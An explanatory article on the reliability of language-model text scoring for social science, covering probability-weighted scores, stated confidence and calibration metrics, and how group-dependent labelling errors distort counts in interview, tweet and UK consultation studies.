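|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6 | 6.7 |
| Answer B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5.3 |

Answers A and B both get a 6 if the model writes its most likely digit. Their probability-weighted averages are 1.4 points apart because the model's other candidate digits are all above 6 for A and all below 6 for B.

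Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, showed that this extra information is real. They had models score pairs of chatbot answers for which people had already chosen the better one. The weighted average picked the better answer more accurately than the most likely digit in 92 of 120 tests. In one benchmark, GPT-4o's most likely digits were tied for 17% of the pairs, and the weighted averages favoured the better answer in 72% of those ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that weighted scores usually did better than single ones.

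Weighting helps much less when a model puts nearly all its probability on one digit. Suppose a more confident model gives 6 a probability of 0.97 for both survey answers and divides the other 0.03 in the same proportions as before. The weighted averages are then 6.04 for A and 5.96 for B, so the gap is tiny. Licht and colleagues saw this in the larger Llama model, whose scores for the advertisements stayed bunched near the ends of the scale even after weighting.

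Reasoning before answering has a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues let GPT-4o write a short explanation first, the spread of its probabilities shrank from about 10% of the scale to 4%. Weighting is probably less useful for newer models that reason by default.

Many commercial models provide few token probabilities or none. GPT-4o's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, and for more than 90% of texts that list lacked at least one of the nine digits. GPT-4o's weighted scores still ranked the advertisements about as well as Qwen's did, presumably because the missing digits were too improbable to matter much. If a model provides no probabilities, a researcher can ask it the same question many times and average the answers, which approximates the weighted average but costs more.

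### Which method came closest to the human scores

Licht and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on labelled examples. They trained DeBERTa, a model about a hundredth the size of the largest ones they prompted, until it usually gave a higher score to whichever text the workers had picked. It could then score a new text without comparing it to others.

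The table compares the methods. The two that rely on prompts use the largest Qwen model, and their prompts included five scored or compared examples. The number in brackets is the root mean squared error, roughly the typical distance from the human score on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

| Method | Fear of immigration | Negative advertisements | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, Bradley–Terry | 0.84 (0.16) | 0.87 (0.19) | 0.56 (0.19) |
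| Direct 1–9, weighted | 0.87 (0.20) | 0.92 (0.17) | 0.66 (0.29) |
| DeBERTa, 1,000 pairs | 0.83 (0.23) | 0.88 (0.20) | 0.70 (0.21) |
| DeBERTa, 2,000 pairs | 0.89 (0.19) | 0.89 (0.19) | 0.73 (0.22) |

Weighted direct scoring had a higher rank correlation than pairwise comparison on all three sets of texts, though only narrowly on fear of immigration. People, by contrast, are usually more reliable when they compare than when they rate. Pairwise comparison had smaller errors on two of the three sets. Weighted scores are probably the better choice for a researcher who only needs the order of the texts, but there is less reason to use them when the distances between texts matter.

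According to the abstract, fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 pairs can match or exceed prompting. In this table, DeBERTa with 1,000 pairs beats the weighted scores only on grandstanding. With 2,000 pairs, it also beats them on fear of immigration. Collecting 2,000 human choices is a small task for a study of many thousands of texts. The resulting model takes little compute to run, and no company can retire it.

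A model can rank texts well and still score them inaccurately. Without examples in the prompt, the larger Llama model and the largest Qwen model ranked the advertisements almost equally well, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.91, but Llama's typical error was 0.29 and Qwen's was 0.13. Adding five examples to Qwen's prompt raised its correlation on the grandstanding statements from 0.60 to 0.66, but also raised its error from 0.21 to 0.29. A researcher who checked only the correlation would have concluded that the examples helped.

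The human reference isn't perfect either. Licht and colleagues picked 60 pairs of survey answers that Qwen and the human scores ranked in opposite orders, and asked four people, two of them authors, to judge each pair without knowing which ranking was Qwen's. The majority sided with Qwen on 41 pairs and with the human scores on one, and the other 18 had no clear result. The pairs were among the most extreme disagreements, and the four judges often disagreed with each other (alpha was 0.41), so the exercise can't show that the model is better than people in general. But it suggests that some of the model's apparent errors are noise in the human scores.

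### Information that doesn't reach the written number

A language model calculates token probabilities in its last step. Before that, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called hidden states. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) tested whether hidden states contain more information than the model's written answers. They used economic statistics, which the models had to recall or guess from training rather than read in a text.

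They gave models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and recorded the number that followed. They also trained a linear regression to predict the true statistic from the model's hidden state at the end of the sentence, which is 4,096 numbers in a small Llama model. The regression was trained on counties in some states and tested on counties in others.

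For well-known statistics such as population, the written answers did at least as well as the regression. For obscure ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the regression did much better, while the written answers clustered on a few values. With the two larger Llama models, the regression's rank correlation with the true figures was on average 0.16 higher than that of the written answers, across data on counties and listed companies.

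The comparison favours the regression because it learned from true figures that the model wasn't given when it wrote its answers. But when the researchers removed the true figures for the statistic in question and trained the regression on other statistics and the model's own written answers instead, its predictions still beat the written answers almost every time, by 0.07 on average. Longer reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. A reasoning model used about 1,800 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the ordinary version, but improved clearly only on the three county statistics that the ordinary version had handled worst.

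The result suggests that a model can give heaped scores even when its internal state distinguishes the texts quite well. Researchers can read that state only in openly available models, and they need some labelled texts to do it reliably.

### Longer scales and repeated runs

A scale from 0 to 100 doesn't necessarily reduce heaping, even though it has more values to choose from. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score pairs of answers, its most likely scores tied in 20% of pairs on a 99-point scale, slightly more than the 17% on a 9-point scale. The extra points became useful only after the researchers weighted the possible scores by their probability.

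In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six models scored 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the students' average and the models' average was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.805 from 0 to 10 and 0.840 from 0 to 100, on a measure that also penalises differences in level. These differences are small, and the best scale varied from task to task, so this is weak evidence for preferring 0 to 5. On the 0–100 scale, the two averages were 11.5 points apart on a typical item, even though each one combined many scores. With gaps that large, the last digit of a single model's score of 67 can't mean much.

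Longer scales can also reduce agreement with human labels. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, the 2026 models' score for matching human labels of political leaning fell as the number of whole-number options grew, from 0.58 with 3 options to 0.48 with 21. The labels are a rough standard because they described the news outlet rather than the individual sentence.

The numbers at the ends of the scale also affect the scores. When the same models rated online comments for toxicity on scales that allowed decimals, they put about half of the comments in the most toxic third of the scale if it was centred on zero, such as −10 to 10, but only 12% to 22% if it started at 0 or 1. The models seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic" wherever it fell. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports that asking for a score between 0.3 and 0.7 instead of 1 to 5 moved 32% of the scores on one benchmark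 by more than 10 points after conversion to a common 100-point scale.

Repeating the same request reduces random variation, but many models vary little to begin with. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, found that nine of 12 models reached a common standard of reliability in a single run, and the other three needed two. Each model still erred in its own direction, so repeating the request made its estimate more precise but left it biased. *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (2026) similarly found that taking the median of several runs barely improved agreement with teachers on answers to music questions.

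Consistently high or low scores matter most when someone uses them to make a decision. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o mini rate 232 papers submitted to a machine learning conference from 1 to 10. They also had it compare the papers in pairs, and used the results to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess. The two methods ranked the papers about equally well, with rank correlations to the reviewers' scores of 0.42 and 0.41. But 97% of the direct ratings fell between 6 and 8. With a pass mark of 6, direct rating rejected 4% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while Elo rejected 66%.

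Huang and Zhou then repeated the analysis on all 11,513 scored submissions, moving each method's pass mark so that it rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers had. Direct rating now agreed with the reviewers slightly better than Elo did, at a quarter of the cost. Its agreement was still poor, at 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pass mark also came from the reviewers' own scores, which a conference replacing its reviewers with the model wouldn't have.

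## Models' stated confidence in their own answers

A researcher who doubts a model's label can ask the model how sure it is. In the nurse example, the researcher would ask for "yes" or "no" and then for a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 means certain. Researchers call this number stated confidence, or verbalized confidence. Any model can produce it, including commercial models whose token probabilities are not available, and it takes only a few extra tokens.

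A model writes its confidence the same way it writes a populism score, so the same tendencies can distort it. But anyone who knows the right answers can check its calibration. Stated confidence also differs from other signals of confidence, such as token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

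### Calibration error, the Brier score and discrimination

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares stated confidence with results. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and measures the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers:

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |*acc_b* − *conf_b*|

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*, *N* is the total number of answers, *acc_b* is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and *conf_b* is the bin's average confidence.

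The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p_i* − *y_i*)²

If an answer's true chance of being right is *q*, then stating a confidence of *p* gives an average Brier score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where lower is better. This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so a model can't improve its average score by exaggerating or hedging. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

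Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(*p*_right > *p*_wrong) + ½ P(*p*_right = *p*_wrong)

An AUROC of 0.5 means the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means every right answer got a higher confidence than every wrong one.

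Suppose three models answer 100 questions and each gets 80 right:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every answer | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 80% for every answer | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 95% for 80 answers (76 right), 20% for the other 20 (4 right) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

The model that always states 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help identify the 20 errors. A researcher could get the same 80% from a validation sample. The last model is much more useful, because checking its 20 low-confidence answers by hand would catch 16 of the 20 errors.

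AUROC has the opposite weakness. A model that gives 96% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1, although its calibration error is about 0.16.

Early research found that instruction tuning tends to damage calibration. As Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) recount in *JEV versus LLMs*, Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that the largest untuned models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that training for chat undid much of this. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's calibration error, measured on its token probabilities, rose from 0.007 to 0.074 during such training. That same year, Tian and colleagues found that the confidence GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the first Claude models stated was often better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated answers, sometimes with half the error. *Evaluating language models as risk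 scores*, a 2024 test of 17 models on US census data, similarly found that instruction-tuned models were overconfident when answering multiple-choice questions and much better calibrated when asked for a probability.

### What models do with a scale from 0 to 100

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on about 3,100 questions covering general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. After each answer, the models rated their confidence from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

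The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible confidence values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right on 85% of those. The ratings weren't consistent between models, since answers GPT-5.2 rated 95 were right more often than answers Gemini rated 100.

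The paper reports AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.88, which indicate that the confidence scores ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, but two of these figures don't fit the rest of the data. Gemini was right on 78% of all questions and on 79% of those where it gave a score of 100. That means about 65% of its wrong answers had the highest possible score, and no right answer can outrank them. Its AUROC could be at most about 0.6, but the paper gives 0.79. The same calculation rules out the 0.74 for Qwen3-30B, which also gave 100 more often than any other score. The other four models most often gave 90 or 95, and their AUROCs are at least possible.

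Dai and Wang then changed the scale to 0–20. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 0.08 to 0.05, and the other five models also improved. They also measured how much of the available information about right and wrong answers the confidence captured, as a ratio with a maximum of 1. The new scale raised this ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for the larger Llama model. The gains are small, and the errors in the AUROCs are a reason to treat these ratios with caution too. A scale from 0 to 5 generally did worse than 0–20, probably because it had too few levels.

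Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did more harm. With 60 meaning "no confidence at all", the models should have spread their ratings between 60 and 100, but the ratings bunched even more tightly near the top, and GPT-5.2's ratio fell to 0.69. The models still often chose round numbers when the scale had an unusual range. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's ratings were multiples of five, compared with 94% on the usual scale. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's ratings were clearly outside the range.

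The calibration error can itself be falsely precise when ratings cluster at a few values. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's error was 0.082 with equal-width bins and 0.051 with bins holding equal numbers of answers, even though the answers and ratings were the same. A difference of 0.01 between two models' calibration errors could easily come from the choice of bins.

### ConfidenceBench

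Developers rarely publish calibration results for their new models, so outside researchers have to measure calibration themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. They kept the questions private so that models couldn't have seen them in training. A quarter of the questions tested spatial reasoning, a quarter precise arithmetic, and a quarter the exact wording of books, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The rest were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The prompt gave the scale more meaning than Dai and Wang's did, by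 explaining that 50 is a coin flip and 25 is a random guess among the four options.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini answered more questions correctly (83% against 76%), while Claude had the lower calibration error. Their Brier scores varied by 0.006 and 0.012 between runs, so a difference in the third decimal doesn't show which is better. The human baseline of 0.105 is also too close to theirs to tell apart. It comes from one volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question, so it doesn't support a comparison between models and people in general.

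Five models scored worse (higher) than 0.1875, the average score for picking an answer at random and stating 25% confidence. That baseline is harder to beat than it looks, because a wrong answer at 25% adds a penalty of only 0.06. Claude Opus 4.1 got 67% of the questions right and scored 0.191. If it had stated 67% every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated but scored about 0.22, so its confidence did contain some information about which answers were right. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.251, slightly worse than the 0.244 it could have scored by stating the same confidence every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite clearly failed, scoring 0.367 despite being right 55% of the time, because it was often highly confident and wrong.

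Larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models weren't always better. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models stated 25% confidence but were right much more often, so some of the questions were evidently easier to guess than intended.

### Ranges that are too narrow

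A model can state its confidence in a yes-or-no answer as a single percentage, but for a quantity it can give a range or a probability distribution. Renda, Ross and Andreas (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, asked models for distributions over 178 statistics. To get statistics that probably hadn't appeared in the training data, they took three large datasets, on salaries (Glassdoor), company finance (PitchBook) and Americans' health (the NHANES survey), and computed averages for randomly chosen subgroups, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood.

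The models chose the type of distribution and its parameters. The prompt made clear that the spread should reflect uncertainty about the average, not variation between individuals.

For a normal distribution, 80% of true values should fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre. On the finance questions, the best models needed about three standard deviations to cover 80% of true values, according to the paper's text, or up to 2.5, according to a chart caption. By either figure, their ranges needed to be about twice as wide. The health ranges were also too narrow, while the salary ranges were too wide. Widening the ranges wouldn't have been enough, because all the models tended to overestimate, so their ranges were centred too high.

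Narrower ranges should at least come with smaller errors. Renda and colleagues found that they did on the health questions, but not reliably on salaries or finance. Changing the reasoning effort, the system prompt or the way of asking made little difference.

They also compared the models' central estimates with averages of a few random records from the data. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average of five records on 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the finance ones and 37% of the salary ones. Against the average of 30 records, it won on 38%, 51% and 9%. Combining the models' estimates with a few records still usually gave a better answer than the records alone. All the models were from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

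*LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) found the same problem in order-of-magnitude estimates. When the researchers asked for a higher level of confidence, the share of the models' ranges that contained the true value often levelled off well below that level. The researchers adjusted the ranges using conformal prediction, which widens them according to how often earlier ranges missed. This method requires questions with known answers, which a researcher estimating something new often doesn't have.

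### Training models to state better confidence

Since the Brier score rewards accurate probabilities, researchers can use it to train a model. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, calculate the probability *q_i* that a model gives to each confidence level *i* from 0 to 100 and then train it to reduce

loss = Σ *q_i* (*y* − *i*/100)²

The loss is the average Brier score over all the confidence levels the model might have written. It is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right, so the researchers only need to know whether each answer was right, not what the model's confidence should have been.

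Three small models were trained on one set of questions, then tested on the same kind of question and on four other question sets. The Llama model's calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.04 on the familiar kind and from 0.23 to 0.13 on average across the other four sets. The Mistral model's error fell from 0.68 to 0.10 on familiar questions and from 0.38 to 0.21 on the others. The Qwen model improved least, and its error on familiar questions was still 0.42. The benefit carried over to new kinds of question, but it was much smaller there.

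In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, to state confidence that matched how often it answered a question correctly in ten tries. Before training, the model stated confidence at or near the maximum on 98% of trivia questions. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 questions ten times each and turned the number of right answers into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Following a preregistered plan, Cacioli left out questions where the model's most common answer was wrong, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. That removed nearly all the low targets, so the model learned to state 95% for nearly everything. Its AUROC fell to 0.51, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

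Cacioli then tried again with the wrong answers included, which wasn't part of the registered plan. The AUROC rose to 0.77, though accuracy still fell by 7.5 points. The model now rated its confidence in almost every answer as either 5% or 95%. It was right on 77% of the answers it marked 95% and on 22% of those it marked 5%. The stated percentages were badly off, even though they separated right answers from wrong ones much better than before. Relabeling the two groups as 77% and 22% would give fairly good calibration on similar questions.

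The lack of low ratings also limits reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three small reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. Training with a Brier-based reward can only adjust ratings that the model produces, so a model that almost never writes 30% is rarely rewarded for writing it when it would be right.

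In one training run, the calibration error fell but the AUROC didn't improve. The trained model's accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was less than 10% lower. In the paper's final results, however, the same training method improved discrimination on the mathematics benchmarks, raising the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82.

Their remedy is to train the model on examples with an even spread of confidence targets before starting the reinforcement learning. This cut the calibration error from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general questions, which the training hadn't covered. An error of 0.18 is large for anyone who wants to read a stated 85% literally.

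### Confidence in labels that people dispute

Most of these tests use questions with one right answer. In text coding, the right label may be a matter of opinion, and what counts as good calibration then depends on how the researcher settles disagreements about the label.

Suppose that each of 100 nurse interviews is so ambiguous that 60% of competent coders would mark it "yes". A model labels every interview "yes" and states 60% confidence. If the researcher checks each label against one randomly chosen coder, the model is right about 60 times and its calibration error is near zero. If the researcher checks against the majority of a large panel, the model is right all 100 times and its calibration error is 0.40. If the model stated 100% instead, the two calibration errors would swap. "60% confident" could mean the share of coders who would agree or the chance of matching the official label,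 and if the prompt doesn't specify which, the model could report either.

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) treats human judgements as a spread of opinion and finds that models reproduce this spread less well than the labels themselves.

Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) ran the most direct test on text scoring in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*. Eight models scored texts for 14 constructs, including formality and politeness, and stated the probability that each score was within a set distance of the human score, such as 10 points out of 100. The calibration error ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, several times what Dai and Wang found on factual questions. GPT-5 mini's ranking of the texts was closest to the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.61, but its calibration error was 0.47.

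Part of this gap may come from noise in the human scores, which was large in GABRIEL's politeness test. But the models had to estimate the chance that their scores would be close to the human scores, so a well-calibrated model would have given lower estimates to account for that noise.

A case study in the same paper shows that filtering by stated confidence can make an estimate worse. GPT-5 nano scored about 4,000 sentences from Federal Reserve meeting minutes on whether they leaned towards higher or lower interest rates. Researchers then estimated how strongly this stance moved with inflation, and the slope was 0.0855 with human labels and 0.0477 with the model's. Keeping only the sentences where the model's confidence was above 90 lowered the slope to 0.0261, when it should have removed mistakes and brought the slope closer to the human one. This is a single analysis of 37 documents with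 a small model, so other cases may turn out differently, but filtering by confidence isn't a safe default.

Researchers can try to correct stated confidence by fitting a curve that maps it to actual accuracy on labelled texts. In one study, doing this with 1,000 labelled texts per dataset cut the calibration error of two small models to about 0.03. It did so mostly by giving every score nearly the same confidence, like the model that states 80% for every answer. The study's preferred adjustment is temperature scaling, which keeps the differences between scores. However, the fitted curve has better Brier scores in the study's own table, at 0.16 to 0.21. Temperature scaling mostly scores around 0.25, the same as stating 50% for every answer.

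Some other tests are more encouraging, at least about very high confidence. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a model judged which of two stories was more like a third and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It agreed with people 92.8% of the time when it gave a 5, but no more often than chance when it gave a 2 or 3. Only 69 comparisons had a 5, so the 92.8% is uncertain by several points. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) found that GPT-4o agreed with human labels on politeness, stance and bias more often when its stated confidence was higher, and used that confidence to choose which texts people should label.

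Results were weaker when models graded students' answers. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the alternatives tested, but it barely helped identify wrong grades, with reported AUROCs of about 0.57 to 0.59.

High confidence can also simply mean that a text is easy for models to agree on. In *A Confidence-Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks*, Zhao and Liu (2025) had eight models make 5,680 coding decisions and found a correlation of 0.82 between the models' average confidence and their agreement with each other. They note that the tasks were easy. Since models often share mistakes, high confidence and agreement don't show that a label is right.

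Token probabilities don't solve the problem of disputed labels either. In *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), models tended to put more of their probability on one label when human coders agreed with each other, but the pattern was clearer in one dataset than in another. Denney and DiGiuseppe compared token probabilities with human codes from political science studies. When GPT-6 Luna judged which of two European parties was further to the right, 74% of its probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99. An open Qwen model was better calibrated, and only 16% of its probabilities were that extreme. They add that calibration depends on the texts as well as the model, so good results on one corpus don't guarantee good results on another.

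Asking for confidence can also change the labels. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) had models label tweets for offensive language and hate speech under several versions of the task. Adding a request for a confidence score changed the share of tweets flagged, in different directions for different models. A researcher who adds the question halfway through a project therefore can't use the validation sample to measure errors under the new prompt until the model relabels those texts with it.

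## How many people said something in interviews and consultations

People who give a language model a pile of interviews or survey answers most often want to know how many of the speakers expressed a certain view. Asking the model how confident it is may help to find some of the wrong labels, but the resulting percentage depends on how the wrong labels balance out. If *p* is the true share, *s* is the share of true cases that the model catches, and *f* is the share of the other texts that it wrongly flags, then

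reported share = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

In the nurse example, a true share of 32% came out as about 36% because *s* was 90% and *f* was 10%. A researcher who knew both rates could calculate the true share from the measured one. This is harder when the rates depend on who is speaking.

### Interviews with Rohingya refugees

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found such a dependence in interviews with parents in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh. Interviewers asked 2,407 parents, some of them Rohingya refugees and others Bangladeshis living nearby, about their hopes for their eldest child. Most answers were short, and the average was about 14 words.

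Trained sociologists read some of the transcripts closely, drew up a list of codes and labelled 789 transcripts by hand, one question and answer at a time. Some codes separated ambitions, such as wanting a child to become a doctor, from aspirations, such as wanting the child to live with dignity. Others recorded whether parents had the money or knowledge to help.

In the first version of the study, from 2023, the researchers tested GPT-3.5, the model then used in ChatGPT, and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. They followed good practice at the time by giving the model a definition and four worked examples for each of 19 codes, and by having it explain its reading of the answer before labelling it.

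They scored the models with F1, a common measure that combines the share of a model's flags that are right with the share of true cases that it catches:

F1 = 2 × right flags / (2 × right flags + wrong flags + missed cases)

GPT-3.5 had an average F1 score of 0.41 across the codes, and the two Llama models had 0.29 and 0.27, where 1 means no mistakes. GPT-3.5 still got 91% of its labels right, because most codes were rare, so "no" was usually the correct answer.

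All three models flagged most codes too often, and they overcounted some codes more than others. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, while GPT-3.5 found them about three times as often. Anyone who read only GPT-3.5's counts would have concluded that these parents cared far more about secular goals than religious ones.

Ashwin and colleagues then checked whether the model's mistakes depended on the parent. For each code, they regressed the model's errors on refugee status, the parent's age, sex and education, the household's income and other traits. The errors were clearly related to these traits for many codes. For example, refugees expressed low ambitions for a child's education significantly more often than their neighbours according to the sociologists' labels, but slightly less often according to GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5's labels also showed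 significantly lower ambitions among parents whose eldest child was a boy, while the sociologists' labels didn't. Interviews in Rohingya were translated an extra time on the way to English, which may be one reason the errors differed between refugees and their neighbours.

The researchers compared the language models with their own method, iQual. For each code, iQual trains a small model, such as a logistic regression, on the hand-labelled answers. It tries various ways of turning the text into numbers, such as counting words, and keeps whichever predicts best on unseen labelled answers. Its average F1 was 0.54, and it made about a third as many wrong labels as GPT-3.5. Its errors were related to the parents' traits for only one of the 19 codes, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. When the researchers added iQual's labels for the remaining interviews to the sociologists'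 own, their estimates stayed about the same and became more precise.

The comparison was uneven, since iQual learned from several thousand labelled answers and the language models saw four examples per code. But researchers need hand labels anyway to find out whether a language model's errors are biased, so they may as well train a small model on them. In 2023, Ashwin and colleagues called this "probably preferable" to using a language model. In the journal version, which also lists Llama 3 among its keywords, they wrote that it "may be preferable". The weaker wording seems right, because GPT-3.5 is long obsolete and the study can't show how large such errors are in current models. It does show that these errors can reverse a finding, and that detecting them requires human labels from both groups.

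### A gap that does not exist

Suppose two hospitals have each lost many nurses, 20% of them because of their shifts. A model reads the exit interviews and, at each hospital, correctly flags 80% of the nurses who left because of their shifts. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other nurses at the first hospital and 15% at the second, perhaps because nurses there often complain about nights before giving another reason for leaving.

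| | True share | Points from true cases | Points from false flags | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 20% | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 0.05 × 80 = 4 | 20% |
| Second hospital | 20% | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 0.15 × 80 = 12 | 28% |

The model's figures differ by 8 percentage points, but the true figures are the same. The first hospital's figure is correct only because its missed cases and false flags, at 4 points each, happen to cancel out.

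More interviews make things worse. This is the 95% interval that the usual formula gives for the gap:

| Interviews per hospital | Reported gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 points | 0 to 16 |
| 2,000 | 8 points | 5 to 11 |
| 20,000 | 8 points | 7 to 9 |

A careful analyst with 200 interviews per hospital would hesitate to conclude that shifts drive out more nurses at the second hospital. With 20,000 per hospital, the analyst would report this with great confidence, and management might rewrite the rota there.

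The usual accuracy figures wouldn't reveal the problem. If both hospitals have the same number of interviews, the model gets 88% of the labels right and has an F1 of 0.73, which is good by the standards of many guides. The problem appears only when somebody checks each hospital on its own and counts missed cases and false flags separately.

Errors that are the same in both groups do less harm. If the model wrongly flagged 5% at both hospitals, a real gap of 10 points would be reported as 7.5, since the reported gap is the real one times (*s* − *f*). The reported gap would be too small but in the right direction, and two equal shares would stay equal. Researchers who know *s* and *f* for each group can correct the shares, and economists have developed methods for this that use hand-labelled texts.

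### A correct total from wrong labels

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) reports a real case of errors cancelling out. Kotte gave three small open models six tweet-labelling tasks, using four versions of the prompt. One task was to decide whether each of 500 tweets was hate speech. According to the human labels, 43.0% were.

| Model | Hateful tweets caught | Other tweets wrongly flagged | Reported share |
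|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 68% | 24% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 95% | 60% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 94% | 53% | 70.6% |

Zephyr got the total right to the first decimal place, but it missed almost a third of the hateful tweets and flagged almost a quarter of the others. A researcher who checked only the total would have picked Zephyr and trusted it. But at the same error rates, Zephyr would report 33% on a platform where 20% of tweets are hateful and 51% on one where 60% are, so a real gap of 40 points would look like 18.

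Mistral and Qwen made the opposite mistake, flagging more than half of the harmless tweets. Kotte suspects that training makes some models reluctant to call a text harmful and others too eager, but notes that the three models differ in too many ways to prove it. When the task was to find offensive language, Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3% of the rest. It was much more reluctant there than on hate speech, so a model's error rates on one task are little help in predicting its error rates on another.

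All three models undercounted opposition to abortion. People had labelled 67.5% of 280 tweets as opposed. Zephyr labelled 28% as opposed and the other two models labelled 44%, mostly because they marked opposing tweets as having no position. Averaging the three models or taking a majority vote would have left most of that error.

Rewording the prompt didn't solve the problem. Asking the models to reason first raised Mistral's figure for opposition to abortion from 44% to 54%, but lowered Qwen's from 44% to 41%. Adding language about safety and fairness lowered Mistral's to 37%. Both models are old and small, at about seven billion parameters, and larger ones would probably make smaller errors. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in any model's totals.

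### How the UK government counts consultation responses

The British government consults the public on its plans several hundred times a year, and some consultations draw more than 100,000 responses. Officials or contractors traditionally read every response and count how often each argument comes up. Consult, a tool built by the government's Incubator for AI, does much of this with language models. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, an official web page, puts the current cost of the work at about £20 million a year and reports early tests suggesting that Consult would be 400 times cheaper.

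Consult first groups similar responses to each question and drafts a long list of themes, then condenses it. Officials who know the policy then merge, split, add or reword themes. Finally, a language model assigns one or more themes to each response, and a dashboard shows how often each theme appears.

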